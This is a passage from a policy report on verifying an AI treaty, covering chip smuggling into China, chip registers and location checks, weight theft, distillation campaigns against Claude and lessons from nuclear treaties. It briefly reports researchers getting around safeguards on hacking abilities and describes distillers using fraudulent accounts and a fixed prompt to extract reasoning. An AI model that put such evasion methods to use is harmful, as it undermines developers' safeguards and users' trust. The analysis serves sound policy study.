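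Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products to China in the quarter ending on 25 October, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200s were meanwhile waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. These figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion buys fewer than 80,000 chips at about $31,000 each, the H100's price in 2025. Either Nvidia had not recorded most of the sales in that quarter or the Hong Kong figure is too high. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments, without saying why.

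The US government went from restricting exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to licensing exports of the H200 in nine months. A treaty could not depend on rules that one government can reverse so quickly.

### How many chips reached China anyway

Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing capacity and 3% of the world's.

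Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many AI chips had been smuggled into China. The first started with indictments and press investigations, which described cases involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounted these for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled the result up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. This gave 530,000. The second estimate multiplied the number of brokers in China, assumed to be between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added chips for buyers who did not use brokers. This gave 700,000.

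The two estimates are close, but they aren't independent, because both draw on some of the same investigations. The first also depends on an assumed detection rate, which Epoch AI chose partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Halving that rate would double the estimate.

Other evidence points to large-scale smuggling. The American think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling, but trade statistics can disagree for innocent reasons.

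In the largest American case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that was sending them on to China. The indictment alleges that $510 million worth reached China. In November 2025 the Justice Department indicted three Chinese nationals for allegedly smuggling chips through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Most of the allegations in Epoch AI's count remain unproven, though one case, involving 1,776 H100s, led to a plea deal.

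### What the controls achieved

China has far less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI finds that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. A Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

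The controls probably explain a good part of this gap, but nobody can say how much. American technology companies have spent enormous sums on data centres and would have led even without the controls. China also turned away chips that the US was willing to sell.

The controls slowed China's access to computing power without cutting it off. Chinese companies bought weakened chips legally, rented better ones abroad and turned to domestic suppliers. In early 2026, Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia over the previous year as China's leading source of AI computing power. This was partly because official Nvidia sales had paused. The comparison also uses rated speeds, which may overstate how chips perform in practice. Chinese developers also continued to produce strong models. According to Asianet Newsable, a House committee concluded that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to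 develop its model.

An export control can succeed by keeping a rival behind, so it might still work if 3% of the world's AI computing capacity were smuggled. Smuggling on that scale would be more serious for a treaty that prohibits the largest training runs, because a single project with enough chips could violate it. The estimated 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents could perform 10^27 FLOP in about 44 days, but only if one owner pooled them.

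Smuggling might also be harder under a treaty. Selling these chips inside China does not break Chinese law, so brokers can trade fairly openly. If China joined a treaty, it would have to outlaw the trade and prosecute the brokers. The American experience is therefore a better guide to how chips might leak to non-members than to how they might leak between members.

### Registers and location checks

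Export controls rely on somebody being able to check where chips are after the sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the controls provide no way to do this. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a register of chip locations. At a minimum, such a register would need to record each chip's identity, owner and address, with a new entry whenever the chip was sold, moved or scrapped.

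Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of illegally diverting chips, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. A register would have shown this difference of about 50,000 much sooner, and Megaspeed would have had to explain it. The difference does not prove that any chips went to China, and Megaspeed denies illegal diversion.

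Parts of a chip register are beginning to appear. American-owned buyers in four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil are exempt from the November 2026 licence requirement if they file monthly reports. Malaysia's trade minister has announced that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). A treaty would have to combine such records, because no single government can follow a chip from Taiwan through Malaysia to its final owner.

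Paper records can be false, so some proposals would have the chip help prove its location. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the message, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. It cannot be in Shanghai, which is more than 3,000 kilometres away. The method depends on keeping the key inside the chip, and it does not show what the chip is computing.

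The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for American chips. The version Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 gave companies six months to add location checks to advanced chips subject to export controls, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*. Exporters would also have to report diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026.

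Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass. This version of the bill would require either location tracking or a system for monitoring inventories. The package would also include two related measures. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act would push allies to restrict chipmaking tools and require American permission to service restricted machines already in China.

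On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for American government audits. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The announcement weakens that claim, at least for customers who cooperate. An owner who wanted to avoid detection could try to disable the software, so inspectors would have to visit whenever a chip stopped reporting.

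Whistleblowers could help catch chip smuggling that tracking misses. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay informants between 10% and 30% of the fines collected, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill still needed House approval.

### Could chip controls defeat their own purpose?

Critics of American export controls argue that they push China to build its own supply chain. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese companies have worked harder on domestic chips since 2022 and that Huawei's Ascend 910C has made significant progress. American officials seem to have concluded that selling the H200 could slow this effort. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, has warned that Chinese chipmakers could disrupt the global industry over the long term. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but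 The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports* also reports that the Chinese government is supporting several of its local rivals.

When Washington allowed sales of the H200, Beijing limited imports and encouraged companies to use domestic processors. This suggests that selling chips to China may not stop it from developing its own either. Beijing may have wanted self-sufficiency all along, or it may have learned from the earlier bans not to rely on American suppliers. The record since 2022 fits both explanations.

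Sources disagree about how long the supply chain will stay this concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten think it is unlikely to disperse in the coming years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the opportunity is narrowing. It cites an estimate that security features built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

A separate Chinese supply chain would matter much more if China stayed out of the treaty. China could then supply itself and anyone else who refused to join, which would make control over TSMC and ASML much less effective. If China joined, inspectors could register chips in Chinese factories as well.

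The other main objection is that China sees chip controls as an attempt to contain its development. After the November 2026 rule, its commerce ministry promised countermeasures to protect China's "sovereignty, security, and development interests", according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). China has good grounds for this view, since the January 2026 rule openly refers to the need to maintain American "technological superiority". Beijing could easily see a safety treaty as the same policy under another name, especially if the treaty required Chinese data centres to use chips that reported their location to Washington.

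Supporters of a treaty can answer that its checks would be mutual. The United States has most of the world's AI computing capacity, so it would have the most to declare. The United States and China would also both need to trust the tracking technology. Some designs for on-chip security use open-source components, which engineers from both countries could examine. They would still have to check that the finished chips matched the published design.

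The choice of limit matters even more, because a treaty that froze each country's stock of chips would preserve an American lead of about seven to one, and China could reasonably call that containment. A common limit on the size of training runs would restrict both countries equally, but it would make the United States lose more of its present advantage than a freeze would.

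## Why would a treaty also have to cover models and software?

A shared limit on training runs would govern how developers make new models, but it would not control finished models, which are files that anyone with access can copy. Even if a developer trained a model in a monitored data centre and the model passed every test, somebody could run a copy in a country that had not joined the treaty.

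Copying takes hours. A model with a trillion parameters, as engineers call the weights, fills one terabyte if each parameter takes up one byte. A terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits, and a fast internet line carries one gigabit (10^9 bits) per second, so the transfer takes:

8 × 10^12 / 10^9 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 13 minutes

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. At one byte per parameter, transferring the model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take a little over six hours.

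Whoever receives the copy doesn't need many chips to run it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold the one-terabyte model. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows 16 outside monitored facilities. Sixteen chips couldn't serve millions of customers, so chip controls would still limit how widely an illegal copy was used. But 16 chips might be enough for a small group that wanted help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

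### Open-weight release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them. Users can also retrain the model to answer requests it used to refuse.

The best open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that open models had trailed by four months on average since January. On its index, which combines many tests into one score, the average gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had already beaten that score in November 2025.

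Other measurements suggest a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber skills as of October 2026. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that outside companies may have run the open models badly in some private tests, which would exaggerate the gap.

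Even eight months would give a treaty's members little time to act. If a dangerous ability first appeared in a closed model, a model with the same ability would probably be free to download within a year.

A cap on training would stop developers from making new open models above the cap, but it could not remove existing ones such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues. A treaty based on safety standards would have to require testing before release, because nobody could withdraw an open model that failed a test afterward.

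### Theft of weights

Developers of closed models keep the weights on computers that they control. A thief who copied the weights would have the whole model and could run it without the developer's checks on users. A treaty might make theft more attractive, since a state that could no longer train a very large model might try to steal an existing one.

There is little public evidence that anyone has stolen the weights of a leading closed model. This is only mildly reassuring, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place, so the owner may never notice. The best-documented recent case involved know-how rather than weights: in January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres. That April, Yusuf Mahmood testified to a House committee, warning that attempts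 to steal American AI could escalate until China's security services gave them substantial support.

American officials also use the word "theft" for distillation, which makes some reports misleading. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes foreign actors "cracking into" American networks to extract models. But the White House memorandum it quotes is about distillation, which requires an account rather than a break-in.

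### Distillation through paid access

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. To distil a competitor's model, a developer sends it many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to answer similarly. The most useful material is the reasoning that the competitor's model produces before its final answer, which some developers hide from customers.

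American companies suspected Chinese developers of distillation well before 2026. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that it had distilled OpenAI's models, as Just Security recounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the first large figures, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the developers went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

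A later Anthropic report gave higher figures, naming seven Chinese developers and attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). At the peak, Alibaba's operators allegedly sent almost three million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each request contained a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning, which Alibaba then used to train its Qwen models.

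Training on this material would take little compute. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each parameter in use and each token, a token being a word or part of one. Suppose that the 151 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, and that the model in training used 30 billion parameters at a time:

6 × 3 × 10^10 × 1.51 × 10^11 = 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP

A thousand H100s at 40% utilisation could do this in about 19 hours, using less than 1% of the compute that went into DeepSeek-R1. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a run of this size would need approval but would not be forbidden. If the exchanges were ten times as long, the run would exceed the draft's limit on further training of existing models.

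The accusations come mostly from companies with a commercial interest in them. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has independently published server logs or training data that would prove them, and that Moonshot has denied developing its models this way. Outside the companies, Toner (2026), a researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the Senate that the evidence of distillation by Chinese companies was strong. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation campaigns and said that the Chinese government was probably aware of them, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

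It is much less clear how much of the strength of Chinese models comes from distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure this. The White House memorandum acknowledges that the copies lack the full abilities of the originals. Distillation therefore seems better suited to catching up than to overtaking. But catching up could be enough to undermine a treaty, because a country outside it could come close to the best models without a training run large enough to attract attention.

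### Algorithms and the people who know them

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, such as selecting better data or building models that use only some of their parameters for each token. These ideas spread through papers, published code and people who change jobs. DeepSeek, for example, published its method for training R1 along with the model.

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, it falls a hundredfold in ln(100) / ln(r) years. If r is 3, a task that needs 10,000 chips today would need 100 after about 4.2 years. The last column shows when the task would fit on 16 chips, the number that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

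| Yearly fall in compute needed | 10,000 chips to 1,000 | 10,000 chips to 100 | 10,000 chips to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.9 years | 7.8 years | 11 years |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 5.9 years |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.6 years |

The true rate is very uncertain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. That is a yearly fall of about 2.8-fold, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

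Comparisons between individual models vary even more. In Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025 was trained with an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP and scored 147.4. Six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 86 times less. That gap overstates how much algorithms improved in those six months. Epoch AI calls the Grok figure speculative, some developers use compute more efficiently than others, and any help Kimi got from distillation would not be counted in its own training compute.

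A treaty might slow this progress, because researchers test new ideas by training models, and a cap would limit those experiments. But AI systems may speed it up by doing more of the research. Scher and colleagues cite independent forecasts from 2025 whose median dates for automating AI research range from 2028 to 2033.

Each time the parties lowered their compute threshold to keep up with better algorithms, smaller and more ordinary projects would come under the treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to cost more as more people become able to break the treaty, and they think hidden facilities will be the first to escape control.

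### What the United States has tried

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first American attempt to restrict exports of model weights specifically. Developers would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that officials would have presumed against granting licences, and that the rule also covered some models trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

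The exceptions were broad. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could export weights to most destinations without a licence, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The rule also exempted open-weight models, and closed models weaker than the best open ones. There is little point in guarding a model when a better one is free, but open models were only months behind, so the exemption for weaker closed models would soon have released most closed models from control. The threshold may also have been too high. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 is right, the rule would not have covered OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025.

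The law firm Pillsbury notes that the Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The United States therefore never found out how well a licensing system for weights would work.

A year later, the same administration went much further. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It followed reports that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the department's claim of authority novel, because the department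 had long advised that using software remotely was not an export.

Two weeks later, the department exempted selected partners and foreign staff from the Mythos restriction, and it withdrew the whole order on 30 June. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) observes that the government explained neither the danger nor why it chose this company. The episode shows that a government can stop remote access to a closed model within hours. It also shows why a treaty would need published criteria that apply to every developer.

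In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that Anthropic had not given the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, though the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. In October the British minister Kanishka Narayan announced that the institute would be able to test the latest models and was already evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes the new access as a reversal of the American policy. Narayan cautioned that Britain relied on another country's technology and had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test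 latest AI models, minister says*.

The British case is awkward for treaty designers because restrictions on moving models can shut out the foreign experts who are supposed to check them. A treaty that controlled access to models would also have to guarantee access for safety institutes, on terms that the developer's home government could not suspend on its own.

### Comparing the remedies

Security standards are the obvious answer to theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights and describes five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one meant to withstand the most capable states. A treaty could require higher levels for more dangerous models. Developers and their governments already want to prevent theft, so this should be among the easier rules to agree on. The main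 difficulty is that foreign inspectors might be spies. Security standards also do nothing about models that the developer publishes or sells access to.

Staged release means giving a model to a few vetted organisations before the public gets it. For example, when the Commerce Department relaxed its order in June 2026, Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 to American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Staged release gives defenders time to fix weaknesses the model can find, and testers time to notice problems. It works best for closed models, because the developer can stop at any stage. Sharing the weights is riskier. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had put them on a public website.

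Customer checks are meant to limit distillation. Companies can verify identities, limit each account's usage, and look for many accounts asking similar questions. Anthropic has tightened verification for the education, research and start-up accounts that distillers had exploited most. It claims that newer safeguards cut the data that distillers obtained by about 90% to 99%, according to IBTimes UK. The same article repeats reports, based on anonymous sources, that the Chinese companies then turned to OpenAI, which had looser defences. If that is right, stricter checks at one company mainly push distillers to another, which is a good case for a common standard across countries. The checks would also have to cover resellers.

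None of these measures prevents better algorithms from making old thresholds obsolete. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. The second category might include methods for training one model across many small, scattered groups of chips. The parties would check compliance by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and tracking where researchers work.

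The restriction on research is the weakest part of their plan in practice. A training run needs thousands of chips, but a new idea may need only a few people and a modest experiment. Inspectors would have trouble telling forbidden research from permitted research, since a technique that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a dangerous one. The restriction would probably slow open work at large companies and universities more than a secret government project. It would still delay the secret project, which could no longer borrow ideas from everyone else.

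A treaty that only set safety standards could revise its compute threshold as algorithms improved, without banning research. A treaty meant to hold a cap for decades would probably need research bans. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, the treaty's limit would have to drop by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years to keep that ability out of reach.

### Objections to controlling models and research

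Scientists who favour open weights argue that outsiders need the whole model to study it properly. They can then look inside it, repeat one another's experiments and find faults that its developer missed. Safety institutes could do some of this through secure access to closed models, but the British dispute shows that such access can depend on a foreign government's goodwill. The objection is a good reason to keep weaker models open. It is less persuasive for a model that has just shown dangerous abilities, because publishing the weights gives attackers the same access as researchers and cannot be undone.

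Free speech protections are a bigger obstacle to research bans than to controls on weights. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over export rules for encryption software, an American appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. The protection is not absolute, and weights are further from ordinary speech because people cannot read them. But scientific papers are plainly speech, and the United States cannot use a treaty to override its constitution. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but it dropped the case after others published similar information. A ban on publishing algorithms could easily end the same way. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which supplier countries coordinate export controls, also exempts most software that is already in the public domain.

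Critics also suspect that safety rules would protect large companies from competition. Open models give customers a cheaper alternative, and the American companies that complain about distillation forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing products. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai describe the American campaign against distillation as a new round of technology controls. The suspicion is reasonable, because copying a model's ability to write office software is a commercial matter, whoever does it. A safety treaty could avoid much of the problem by restricting only the transfer of abilities shown to be dangerous in the treaty's own tests. Licences and security rules would still be harder for small developers to afford, so they should apply only to models that reach that level of danger.

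Poorer countries have the most to lose from limits on open weights. A university or hospital that downloads a model can run it on local computers, adapt it to a local language and keep its data at home. Remote access to a closed model is a poor substitute if the supplier's government can end it. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers worldwide lost access to its best models for 18 days because of a US government decision. Scher and colleagues propose keeping existing models available and offering member countries access to computing infrastructure for permitted uses. That would help, but those countries would need a firm right to continued service, and the treaty would have to bind the United States and China to provide it.

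## What do arms treaties and export-control groups show?

Countries without nuclear weapons asked for a similar guarantee in the 1960s. They would give up the bomb only if they could still have nuclear power. Designers of AI agreements borrow more from the resulting treaty than from any other, though they have few precedents to choose from. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements that require verification, meaning checks on whether the parties keep their promises, but only two other major ones since the Second World War. These are the ban on chemical weapons and a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe that its parties have since abandoned.

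### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. It counts the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and must let inspectors check all its nuclear material. In exchange, the treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and requires members to help one another develop it. It also commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The text is on the UN disarmament office's page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

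The five nuclear states recognized by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have kept their weapons, and India, Pakistan and Israel built theirs without ever joining. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, though President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. The treaty is probably only part of the reason, since many countries that could have built a bomb relied on American or Soviet protection instead.

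An earlier American proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under the control of an international authority. It failed because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to make the American lead permanent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapon from everyone else. They doubt that the leading AI powers will agree on much until they too share an idea of what makes them safe. If they are right, a treaty that froze each country's stock of chips would probably fail for the same reason as the Baruch Plan.

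### Counting uranium and counting chips

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the inspections. Each state declares how much nuclear material its sites hold and reports what arrives and leaves. Inspectors take measurements, check seals, review camera footage and calculate:

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The agency looks for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It aims to detect such a loss within about a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon, and within a year if it still needs a lot of processing.

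This method works less well at large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with a 1% error, its records can be off by 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Chips are easier to account for because inspectors can count them exactly and give each one a serial number.

The same reasoning gives a rough significant quantity for chips, which is the number that could finish a forbidden training run before the next check:

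chips = compute threshold / (time between checks × FLOP per second × utilisation)

With monthly checks, about 965 missing H100s running at 40% utilisation could reach a threshold of 10^24 FLOP before the next check, and 965,000 could reach 10^27. With yearly checks, the numbers fall to 79 and 79,000. Under the strictest of the proposed prohibitions, monthly inspectors would have to notice that about 120 eight-chip servers had gone missing. A smaller batch would also reach the threshold eventually, because a missing chip keeps working until somebody finds it.

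### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Material accounting covers only what a state declares. Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that the routine inspections had not covered.

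The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that its board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts and certain research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can demand access at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They can also take swabs, which may reveal tiny traces of enriched uranium or plutonium.

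States can refuse the protocol. According to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025), which reprints the agency's figures, 182 states had comprehensive inspection agreements in 2024 and 137 of them also had the protocol. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 states. For another 61 with the protocol, it could reach that conclusion only about the material they had declared.

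Countries with very little nuclear material can suspend most of the usual checks under a "small quantities protocol". The IAEA's board decided in 2005 that the original version was a weakness in the system, but the agency reports that 15 states still had it at the end of 2024. Negotiators of an AI treaty might be tempted to exempt countries with few chips in the same way. This would be risky, because a company could build a data centre in an exempt country before the treaty's members agreed to close the gap.

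### Iran and the loss of access

An exiled opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes what followed. Inspectors confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. A 2015 deal limited Iran's nuclear programme and gave inspectors extensive access. The United States left the deal in 2018, although the IAEA had found Iran in compliance, and Iran later began to exceed the agreed limits.

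The IAEA has not had access to Iran's key nuclear sites since June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed some of them. In November 2026 it reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material from peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

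Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that the attacks had made normal inspections legally untenable (IAEA, 2026). Some members of Iran's parliament want to leave the NPT. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* quotes one who complained that membership had not protected the country's nuclear sites. In mid-November a senior lawmaker was still calling for withdrawal, according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026).

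Governments that have to declare their data centres will have the same worry, because a complete register of AI chips would also be a list of targets. The worry would be especially strong in a country that feared an attack by one of the treaty's leading members. The register could still help that country by showing that it had no secret project to attack.

### How states leave

An NPT member can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after inspectors had found discrepancies in its plutonium figures, and suspended the notice a day before it took effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. According to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), it argued that it had already served all but the last day of its earlier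 notice. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

Bunn and Timerbaev (2005) point out that a state may withdraw only because of events related to the treaty's subject, which it must explain to the other members and the Security Council. In practice, the departing state decides for itself whether the events qualify. The treaty also doesn't require it to return equipment it acquired as a member.

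The NPT's three-month notice period for withdrawal may be long enough to complete a forbidden AI training run. About 322,000 H100s, or 1.6% of the world's AI chips, could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. Copying that notice period in an AI treaty would therefore be a mistake unless inspectors kept control of the chips until it ended.

Agreements between two rivals can break down without either formally leaving. New START limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia and let each inspect the other. Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries promised to keep to the limits, but without inspections neither could fully verify that the other was doing so, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues also depends on two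 rivals, the United States and China, and a crisis over Taiwan could stop its inspections too.

### Nuclear suppliers after India's test

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. India had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it hadn't broken that treaty. Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in 1975 and published common export rules in 1978. Their group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members.

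The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no inspectors and no power to punish anyone. Its members agree on lists of sensitive goods, license exports under their own laws and tell one another which sales they have refused. In 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, they added goods with both civilian and nuclear uses, such as precision machine tools. They also agreed to sell reactors and nuclear fuel to countries not recognised as nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty only if those countries opened all their nuclear activities to inspection. In 2008 the United States, which wanted India as a partner, persuaded the members to exempt India from this condition, but they did not exempt Pakistan.

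Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement", proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would work like the NPT's export rule. That rule forbids members to export nuclear material or specialised equipment to countries without nuclear weapons unless inspectors will have access to it there. Under Belfield's agreement, states would track their most advanced chips and follow the safeguards of a new international AI agency. Countries would have a reason to join, because those that stayed out couldn't buy the best chips. This would work only as long as the exporters all refused to sell to non-members, and the Indian exemption suggests that they might not.

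Suppliers have had less success controlling know-how. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Buyers still needed thousands of precisely made machines and years of work to make a bomb, whereas someone who steals an AI model's weights needs only enough chips to run the model.

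### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Members have agreed to file annual reports on their research centres, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks, but many do not. The convention has no inspectors, and a member can leave on three months' notice.

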